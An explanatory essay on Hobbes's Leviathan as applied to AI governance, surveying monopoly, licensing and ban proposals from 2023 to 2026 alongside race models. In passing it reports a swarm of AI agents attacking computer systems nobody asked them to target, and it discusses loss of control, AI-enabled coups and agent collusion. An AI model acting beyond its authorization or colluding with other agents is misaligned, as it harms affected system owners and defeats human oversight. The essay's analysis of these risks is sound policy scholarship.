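# Hobbesian security arguments for concentrating control over dangerous AI

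## Hobbes's argument and its application to AI

According to the Hobbesian argument, one body should control the most powerful AI systems because the companies and states competing to build them cannot trust one another to hold back. The argument is modeled on *Leviathan* (1651), which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English Civil War. Hobbes wanted to explain why anyone should submit to a government. He argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, even when most of them mean no harm. His solution was a sovereign that could compel everyone under it and that nobody could compel.

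### From fear to a sovereign

In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people are equal enough in strength that no one is safe. The weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others who face the same threat. This rough equality also gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something only one can have will each think it worth competing for. Someone who plants and builds must therefore expect a group to come and take the harvest, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger from others.

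Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion. Diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them attack for safety.

Hobbes's argument depends mostly on diffidence, because it affects even people who want nothing from their neighbors. Suppose a farmer would happily live within modest bounds, but some of the people around him enjoy conquest and grow stronger with each victory. If he only defends himself, he will eventually lose. His safest course is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or by wiles, until nobody is left who could endanger him. His peaceable neighbor can reason the same way, and each knows that the other can. The argument doesn't require everyone to be greedy or cruel. Scholars once commonly read Hobbes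 as a psychological egoist, someone who thinks that people act only from self-interest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that most now reject that reading.

Hobbes calls this condition war, though later writers call it the state of nature. By war he means the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. Under such uncertainty nobody farms, builds or trades for the long term, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He concedes that the whole world probably never lived like this at one time. His evidence is civil war, a crude picture of the peoples of America, and the habits of his readers, who locked their doors at night although they had laws and officers to protect them. On this definition,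 a race between AI companies could count as war before any attack took place.

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that a treaty will fail without a power to enforce it. He holds that people have reason to give up their right to use any means of self-defense, but only if others give it up too, since anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. If two enemies agree that one will disarm today and the other next month, the first has no assurance that the second will comply. Any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement, and if the first disarms anyway, he puts himself at his enemy's mercy. If a power over both can punish the second for cheating, the first no longer has good reason to fear, so he must keep his word.

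Hobbes thought promises could bind even without a sovereign. A prisoner freed on a promise of ransom, for example, owes the ransom because his captor has already done his part. Suspicion voids an agreement only if it rests on something the parties did not know when they agreed. The difficulty is for whoever has to act first. Pride in keeping one's word might help some people overcome this, but Hobbes thought such pride too rare to rely on.

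"Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, and he goes on to rule out the half measures. A small alliance gives no security, because a few recruits on the other side tip the balance and invite an attack. A large crowd gives none either if its members each follow their own judgment about how to use their strength, and an alliance for a single war breaks up once the common enemy is gone. That leaves a covenant of everyone with everyone else. Each person gives up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same, and accepts whatever the sovereign then does as his own act. (Hobbes thought that conquest could produce a sovereign as well.)

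Hobbes gives the sovereign broad powers, which he lists in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. The sovereign judges what peace requires and may act before trouble starts. He decides which doctrines people may teach and which books they may publish. He makes the rules of property, settles all disputes, declares war, commands the army and taxes his subjects to pay for it. He also appoints officials, punishes offenders and hands out honors. His subjects cannot accuse him of breaking the covenant, because they made it with one another and he promised nothing. Hobbes designed the covenant this way because, if ruler and subjects disagreed about whether the ruler had kept his terms, no judge would stand above them both, and they would be back to settling it by force.

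Hobbes also held that these powers cannot be separated. Courts are useless without an army to enforce their rulings, and an army is useless without taxes. He blamed the civil war on the opinion that King, Lords and Commons could divide such powers among themselves. His argument challenges proposals to give a body a narrow mandate, meaning exclusive power over only a short, defined list of dangerous activities. An agency with the power to close an illegal data center also needs money, inspectors, some way to settle disputed facts, and force to use when the owner refuses.

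Hobbes answered the complaint that such a ruler could make his subjects miserable by arguing that the worst any government does is hardly noticeable compared with the calamities of civil war. He added that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength comes from the vigor of his subjects. John Locke, writing later in the century, thought it foolish to accept such a ruler for the sake of security.

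While Hobbes argued about what people ought to accept, the German sociologist Max Weber described what modern states do. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture that History Today's *World Wide Weber* dates to 28 January of that year, Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Burglars don't break this monopoly, because few people think they have a right to use force. Private guards don't break it either, because they may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber's state therefore controls who may use force within its territory, but it need not be the only one using it. An AI monopoly, in which one body alone may build or hold the most powerful AI systems and can stop others from doing so, is stricter. A government that licensed five companies to build such systems would have something like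 Weber's monopoly, but not an AI monopoly.

### The argument in six premises

The newsletter essay *Lev-AI-athan* draws the parallel outright. Hobbes's sovereign held a monopoly on violence, and an "AI Leviathan" would hold one on "certain decisive capabilities", so that nobody else could use them to destroy the world. The essay often pictures an AI system as the ruler. The argument does not need that, since the monopolist could equally be a government, a company or a joint project of several states. Call anyone who builds the most capable AI systems, whether company, state or joint project, a developer. The argument then runs:

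1. Developers have no effective common power over them.
2. Their systems can do catastrophic harm.
3. Defense and mutual restraint cannot contain that harm.
4. An AI monopoly could contain it.
5. The monopoly would be less dangerous than what it replaces.
6. Someone can establish the monopoly without causing the catastrophe that it exists to prevent.

The conclusion that one body should hold a monopoly on AI depends on all six premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all six are true at about 25%.

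Premise 1 is Hobbes's starting condition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and argues that neither is meaningfully regulated. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. An order the president signed on 2 June asks some companies to voluntarily submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release. The word "effective" in the premise covers cases like this, where rules exist but nothing compels a developer to follow them.

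The harm in premise 2 could come about in two ways. People might use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, or developers might face loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Most discussions of loss of control concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference between the two harms matters for premise 4. A monopoly keeps weapons out of other hands, at least if it can detect and stop a hidden rival project. It doesn't directly protect against loss of control, because a monopolist can lose control of its own system too. It would reduce that risk only if having no rivals led the developer to take more time and care.

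Premise 3 combines two claims that can fail separately. Defense is hopeless if the technology has offense dominance, meaning that attacking is so much cheaper or more effective than defending that defenders cannot keep themselves safe on their own. Mutual restraint is hopeless if developers face Hobbes's problem of who moves first and cannot get around it. Someone can therefore think AI is very dangerous and still reject the argument at this premise. Ferguson, for example, fears both races but does not argue for a monopoly, because he thinks restraint is possible. He recommends a détente between the superpowers, built on AI arms control.

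Premise 5 rests on Hobbes's assurance that rulers need vigorous subjects. AI may weaken that assurance. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how a single person might have access to millions of superintelligent systems, which could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. A ruler with such systems would depend much less on vigorous subjects. Premise 6 gets the least support from *Leviathan*. When Hobbes introduces the two routes to sovereignty in chapter 17, he does not consider the harm that a failed attempt at either would cause.

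The last two premises also have to hold by a large enough margin when taken together. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe under the best arrangement short of a monopoly. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophe once a monopoly exists, counting tyranny as a catastrophe, and *t* the chance that the attempt to set one up causes a catastrophe by itself. The attempt lowers the total risk only if

*t* + (1 − *t*)*m* < *r*.

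Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 20%, *m* is 12% and *t* is 10%. The left side is then 20.8%, just above *r*, so the world is slightly safer if nobody attempts a monopoly, even though the monopoly would be clearly safer than what it replaces and the attempt would probably go well. The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny would want to weight them differently.

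### Three levels

People make this argument about three different groups of rivals, and a premise that holds for one group can fail for another.

The first group, companies within a state, already has a sovereign with police and courts. Ferguson describes the American position as a conscious decision not to regulate. That is quite different from Hobbes's state of nature, and ordinary legislation might be enough. Multinational companies complicate this. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (Da Silva, 2022), based on interviews with corporate security chiefs and senior executives, notes that such companies answer to no single sovereign and can press for different rules in different countries. Hobbes also worried about overly powerful corporations and compared them to worms in a man's entrails.

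States fit Hobbes's premises better than companies do because they have no power above them. Hobbes himself used kings as an example, comparing them to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. A monopolist among states would have to be an international body or a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the rest that it can set and enforce rules among them without being their legal sovereign. A government that merges its companies into one national project ends the race at home, but it may well frighten a rival government into going faster.

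The third group is AI systems themselves, particularly agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that many agents with separate goals could produce something like the state of nature. It proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI agents that pool their power to restrain any dangerous one, but concedes that this would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) similarly argues that agents that meet on the open internet without shared rules or any way to settle disputes do not yet form a society.

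Two simulations offer differing evidence about what a sovereign would do for such agents. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents built on language models began by robbing one another. After robberies, some agreed to obey others, until every agent was subordinate, directly or through a chain, to a single sovereign. This result calls for caution because it follows Hobbes's famous account almost step by step, and the models may have learned that account from human writing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in games about sharing a common resource. Adding a dominant agent cut the survival rate by 64.9% on average. The dominant agent could take more than the others because of its place in the turn order and its extraction rights, but the game gave it no way to punish overuse. The result is therefore stronger evidence against unequal power than against enforcement.

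Some designers want to enforce agreements among AI agents without a ruler. *AgentCity* (2026) quotes Hobbes on covenants and proposes "the sword without the sovereign", in which smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically) would penalize an agent that breaks an agreement. Somebody still has to write the terms and settle disputes over facts that the program cannot check. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training cannot guarantee an agent's good behavior, so safety has to come from outside the agent, through explicit rules, monitoring and sanctions. They also warn that agents that behave well on their own can drift into collusion when they interact. Hobbes's subjects create a sovereign to protect themselves, but the people AI agents might harm are not parties to any covenant among the agents, and a lasting peace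 among the agents could leave those people worse off.

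## Proposals for concentrated control of AI, 2023 to 2026

Most proposals for controlling dangerous AI concern companies and states rather than AI agents. They differ on who, if anyone, may build it. For example, a law might limit the amount of computing used to train a system. Under an AI monopoly, only one body may exceed the limit. Under licensing, any developer may exceed it after satisfying a regulator. Under a universal prohibition, nobody may exceed it, including whoever enforces the rule.

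All of these arrangements need someone who can find violators and stop them, so a ban requires the coercive power that Hobbes called the sword as much as a monopoly does. They differ in whether anybody ends up holding the dangerous AI. A licensing agency can shut a developer down without being able to build what the developer builds. An agency that enforces a ban has no dangerous AI to misuse, although it still has inspectors and the power to punish. A worldwide cap on training is a prohibition, but an exemption for one laboratory would give that laboratory a monopoly.

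### A single international laboratory

In his April 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the AI start-up investor Ian Hogarth proposed restricting the development of "God-like AI" to one laboratory. He used the term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own. In his thought experiment, "The Island", experts would try to build it in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the systems outside the island until they were provably safe. Hogarth would treat narrower AI more like new drugs, which companies may develop but must put through trials.

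His reasons are close to Hobbes's. He writes that many people at the leading companies privately admit they have no way to slow down together, and he believes they would welcome governments stepping in. He owned a small stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2021, 42% of Anthropic's team worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but he still thought the company was stuck in the same race as its rivals.

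Hogarth also objected on democratic grounds that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone on Earth. The Island would address this objection only if the public controlled it, and he says little about who would run it. His model is Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments have run Cern together without a profit motive for about 70 years, which makes it a good precedent for a large shared laboratory but not for the ban, because no treaty stops anyone else from building a particle accelerator.

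Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, developed a similar idea in more detail six months later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly any cognitive task. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world that could train advanced AI, which they themselves call a monopoly. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. They want control to begin before training because a system might improve quickly during training, and testing only finished systems would then be too late.

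Member states would enforce the limit by making cloud-computing companies block any training run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, since the companies already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also restrict exports of advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the process starting with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries, which could become the basis for a treaty. They leave aside whether this is politically feasible.

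MAGIC would have no rivals, and its mandate would require it to use that freedom to work carefully. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as existing ones, try to prove them safe, and move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing the work might slow safety research, since many groups trying different approaches would probably learn faster. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though it would be harder to secure.

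The main checks on MAGIC, apart from its safety mandate, come from its membership. Any country could join, and members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries. To keep the research secret, researchers would work in separate compartments, have their private lives monitored, and could go to prison for leaking. For the same reason, Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries take part in the moratorium but far fewer in the most advanced research. They do not explain how members would vote or how they could remove the consortium's leaders. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, would also have MAGIC, the only legal builder of advanced AI, prevent others from developing it illegally.

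### National projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the United States government to take charge of AGI development. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. The leading American companies would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might keep their private owners and work under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon.

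One of Aschenbrenner's reasons is the risk of theft. He doubts that a private company can keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from Chinese intelligence, and anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. This supports government security around the laboratories, but does not by itself show that there should be only one laboratory.

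Aschenbrenner gets closer to that further argument when he discusses safety. A developer with a lead might want to give up some of it to solve safety problems, but Western companies would have to agree to do so together, and at least one might refuse. He doubts that ordinary regulation could handle this. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous safety results when they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a military chain of command for such decisions.

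Aschenbrenner relies on American constitutional checks on the project, including Congress, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the US military could already seize power, and that Americans do not guard against this by letting private companies keep nuclear arsenals. He expects civilian uses of superintelligence to return to private companies once the initial danger has passed, while military uses stay with the government.

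Within the United States, the project would be close to an AI monopoly. Internationally, it would start as one competitor among others and become a monopolist only if it beat China and then enforced the nonproliferation regime that Aschenbrenner wants for everyone else. The United States would then be a hegemon, but its path to that position looks more like Hobbes's sovereignty by conquest than his covenant. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, although he also calls the project the only sane option.

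The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon asked for something that sounded similar. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the top recommendation of the 32 in the Commission's annual report of 19 November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Axios interviewed two of the commissioners for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

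The recommendation calls for a faster American competitor and leaves every other developer free to compete, although the comparison to the Manhattan Project makes it sound like a monopoly. In Hobbes's terms, this is anticipation, which means building up strength before a neighbor does. Hobbes thought a sovereign would make anticipation unnecessary, but the recommendation does not provide for one.

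By 2026 the argument in the United States had turned to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and some senior Trump administration officials held early talks with companies about taking shares or a part of the profits. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column of 30 October, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he added that the owners should get nothing in return, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to take the companies, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

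Ackerman describes this as a question of sovereignty, which recalls Weber's definition of the state. Nationalizing AI companies would not by itself create an AI monopoly. A government could own five AI companies and still let them race one another, and foreign developers would continue as before.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and the "soft" kind that works through shares and profit-sharing. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-own AI companies would end up deciding which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks history shows that government control of communications technology endangers speech and freedom as well as innovation,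 and he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's point about innovation will not persuade someone who thinks competition makes AI dangerous, since reducing competition is partly their aim. His warning about freedom is harder to dismiss because it challenges premise 5, that the monopoly would be less dangerous than what it replaces. A believer in the Hobbesian argument might even share his dislike of government shareholdings, since a government that earns money from companies in a race has a reason to let them keep racing.

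### Bans that bind everyone

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a moratorium with one exception, but others have drafted agreements that give no one a permanent exception. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

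Scher and colleagues considered a joint international project and rejected it for now. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, including governments and international bodies. They see racing as only part of the problem, because even a single careful developer might build something it couldn't control.

The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold Hausenloy and colleagues had chosen. That threshold is stricter now than it was in 2023. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology,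 but the United States or China could veto them.

To enforce this, the coalition would track the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

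That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, a capability level that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could reach it in nine days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI methods, a step they admit is normally a bad idea.

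An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls, and anyone caught working toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then possibly action to disrupt the work. The coalition would look much like a sovereign to countries outside it, but between the United States and China it would remain a treaty that depended on each side's ability to inspect the other. No one would have the power to settle disputes between the two, which Hobbes thought a sovereign must have.

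Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. They think the current course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, between one and ten people might hold that power. They would keep the ban in place for decades if necessary. Their possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously, so the ban might end in something like MAGIC. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for these measures, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

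### Licensing and slower development

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for international inspection of advanced AI projects in May 2023. Their *Governance of superintelligence* compares the body they want to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organization that inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing, require audits, and restrict how developers release their systems. Projects below that level would need no license. Companies could adopt parts of the proposal voluntarily before countries made them law.

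OpenAI also suggested that governments might set up a joint project that would include "many current efforts", or that everyone might agree to cap how fast capabilities grow each year. The joint project need not be a monopoly, since it might not include every effort. OpenAI wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange it. It opposed a complete stop partly because enforcing one would take something like a global surveillance regime. But an inspectorate must also find every large project before it can inspect it, and OpenAI proposed to do this by tracking computing and energy use. The proposal by Scher and colleagues also starts with tracking.

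In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed recent case for slowing AI development while several developers keep working. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. Developers would have to put their most powerful models through tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

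By September he had concluded that tests were not enough. AI systems were contributing more and more to building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

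Amodei accepts much of the Hobbesian diagnosis. He writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government help. But he thinks competition can also reward care. Anthropic tells recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Hobbes would not rely on people's pride in keeping their word, and Amodei is betting that a reputation for caution is a stronger motive than that pride.

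He rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is a diffidence argument. His company would also be among the developers that continued.

According to Ackerman, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only when the expected harm exceeded 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He takes these numbers as further evidence against leaving AI to the companies. But any licensing system that grants any licenses has to set a limit on acceptable danger, no matter who writes the rules.

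In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an international AI organization similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* notes. Such a body would inspect AI developers without making the UN or anyone else the only developer.

| Proposal | Who could build the most powerful AI | How it would come about | Main checks | Type |
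|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, 2023 | One secure laboratory | Agreement among companies and governments | Proof of safety before release | International monopoly |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspected developers, perhaps with a joint project | Voluntary steps, then national and international rules | Inspection and public oversight | Licensing |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | MAGIC | National moratoria, then a treaty | Open membership and a safety mandate | International monopoly |
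| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An American-led project | Company mergers and government contracts | Congress, courts and military law | National monopoly seeking hegemony |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | An American program and all its rivals | Funding from Congress | Congress's control of the money | State-backed competitor |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Nobody, until conditions improve | American-Chinese agreement, then wider membership | Mutual inspection and vetoes | Prohibition |
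| Amodei, 2026 | Several developers | Company commitments, laws and diplomacy | Outside evaluators and audits | Licensing with speed limits |
| Ackerman, 2026 | Nationalized companies | Seizure by the US government | Public ownership | Nationalization |

### Hammond's use of Hobbes

These proposals mostly draw on more recent history than the English Civil War. Hogarth looks to CERN, Aschenbrenner to the Manhattan Project, and Scher and colleagues to decades of arms control treaties. The reasoning can still be Hobbesian. Scher and colleagues describe the people racing toward superintelligence as trapped in a collective action problem, citing Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

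The economist Samuel Hammond explicitly draws on Hobbes but does not propose a monopoly. In the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he treats Hobbes's problem as one of negative externalities, the harm that people's actions do to others. He argues that as technology lets individuals do more harm, they come into conflict more often, which tends to lead to either civil strife or harsh enforcement. AI could both increase the harm individuals can do and make enforcement easier. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railroads and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor.

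Hammond fears what he calls an AI Leviathan, an all-seeing government that might keep AI to itself. But he expects a different outcome in countries like the United States, where constitutional rights limit how closely the government may watch its citizens. Employers, landlords and online platforms face fewer limits, so much of the work of keeping order could pass to private companies.

In the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines governments continuing to weaken until the 2040s. Americans who can afford it live in privately secured enclaves, and a group of engineers is about to switch on a superintelligence that no government is strong enough to stop. A state that weak could not run an AI monopoly or enforce a license or a ban. Hammond wants liberal governments to adopt AI themselves, give up the functions it makes obsolete, and work out a new social contract that protects liberty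 from both anarchy and despotism.

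## Whether competition among AI developers is a state of nature

American AI companies are already subject to courts and police, so if they race anyway, it is because Congress has not made racing illegal or expensive. The first premise of the Hobbesian argument, that developers have no effective common power over them, is true of companies only as long as legislators do not restrain them.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that a company that deploys AI agents without properly checking their work keeps the profits, while the risk of disaster falls on everyone. They recommend fixing this in law, with liability rules that would make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. For the worst harms, a regulator would have to step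 in before anything went wrong.

States have no such regulator above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state but struggles to do so between states. It also points out that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The lack of a common power over states therefore helps explain why so little law governs American companies. So the premise that AI developers are in a state of nature depends mostly on whether states are in one.

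### The analogy between people and states

Hobbes compared sovereigns to gladiators in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. But he added that their rivalry does not produce the misery of individuals who live without a government, because sovereigns protect their subjects' ability to work.

Hobbes never suggested that sovereigns should escape the state of nature between them by submitting to a world government. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, the international relations scholar Bull (1981) thinks the idea of a covenant among sovereigns didn't occur to Hobbes. Bull adds that Hobbes's solution to civil war, an all-powerful sovereign in each country, makes peace between countries harder to achieve.

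The AI race has so far fitted Hobbes's qualification quite well, since developers invest years ahead and sell their products around the world. But the qualification assumes that rivalry between sovereigns leaves most of their subjects' lives intact. If AI can do catastrophic harm, as the second premise holds, a government that races endangers its subjects' industry, which it is supposed to protect. How far the qualification applies to AI therefore depends on how dangerous AI is.

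The political theorist Beitz (1999), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, which he first published in 1979, asked what would have to be true for states to resemble Hobbes's individuals. He gave four conditions:

- States are the only actors.
- They have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can run its internal affairs independently of what the others do.
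- Without a superior power to enforce rules of cooperation, no state can reliably expect the others to keep them.

Beitz argued that international relations met none of these conditions. AI developers do somewhat better as Hobbesian individuals, but the fit is uneven.

The United States and China are clearly not independent of one another. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Individuals in Hobbes's state of nature do not trade in this way. This dependence gives each side something to lose from a complete break, and gives the United States a way to put pressure on China without force. It is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

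There are also actors other than governments and companies. Beitz thought that groups with interests in several countries could push governments to cooperate, although he didn't think they always would. In AI, some of these groups push against cooperation. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected to the United States created almost the entire story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains from policies that favor speed.

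Equality is the most interesting condition because AI might change whether it holds. Bull doubted that states are as vulnerable as people, who have to sleep and can die from a single blow. A state can post guards around the clock and often recovers from defeat. States are also unequally vulnerable, since a great power or an island has less to fear than a small country with hostile neighbors. Bull asked whether nuclear weapons had made states as fragile as Hobbes's individuals. He answered that the weapons had not made states equal, and that many people thought mutual fear had made life without a world government more tolerable.

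AI developers are very unequal too, and a small laboratory could not defeat a leading one by strength. But it could destroy the leader by accident if it built a system that nobody could control. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a form of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Loss of control would thus restore a kind of Hobbesian equality, but without the benefit that Bull described, because the threat of retaliation can deter only the decision to risk an accident, not the accident itself.

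Equality also mattered to Beitz because nobody can safely take the first step toward cooperation when everyone is equally vulnerable, but a much stronger party sometimes can. A developer with a long lead could slow down or open itself to inspection before its rivals did, as Anthropic has begun to do with outside evaluators.

The condition about expectations describes AI best. Beitz could point to postal agreements, trade rules and health organizations that states mostly obeyed without a world police force. Developers have no comparable record of keeping limits on powerful AI, and hardly any limits bind them. That does not show they could never come to expect compliance from each other. Whether they could depends on what each developer wants, and game theory helps to distinguish the possible cases.

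### How the payoffs decide the game

People who think the race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust game, each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Two developers who distrust each other will race in either game. If each becomes certain that the other will pause, they will both pause in a trust game but still race in a prisoner's dilemma.

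Hobbes's argument includes both trust games and real conflicts of interest. His farmer, who would be content with modest bounds, is in a trust game with his peaceable neighbor, and cooperation fails only because the neighbor might be a conqueror. But Bull reads Hobbes as thinking that two states that both seek safety through superior power have a real conflict of interest, since they can't both be superior, and better information would not resolve that conflict.

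Formal models of AI races began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has some capability, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *n* teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

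1 − *μ*/(*en*),

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams run an 80% risk.

This partly supports the case for a monopoly, since fewer teams usually means less danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But in the same example, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk from 50% to zero without merging them. The model also leaves out what a merged team might do with its power.

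Armstrong and colleagues assume that one of the teams will build powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether states should want anyone to build superintelligence at all. They argue that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that anything that powerful would also endanger the state building it. The state might lose control of the system, the few people who controlled it might overthrow democracy at home, or a rival might attack to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust game, in which states should prefer that nobody build superintelligence and each should hold back if it trusts the other to.

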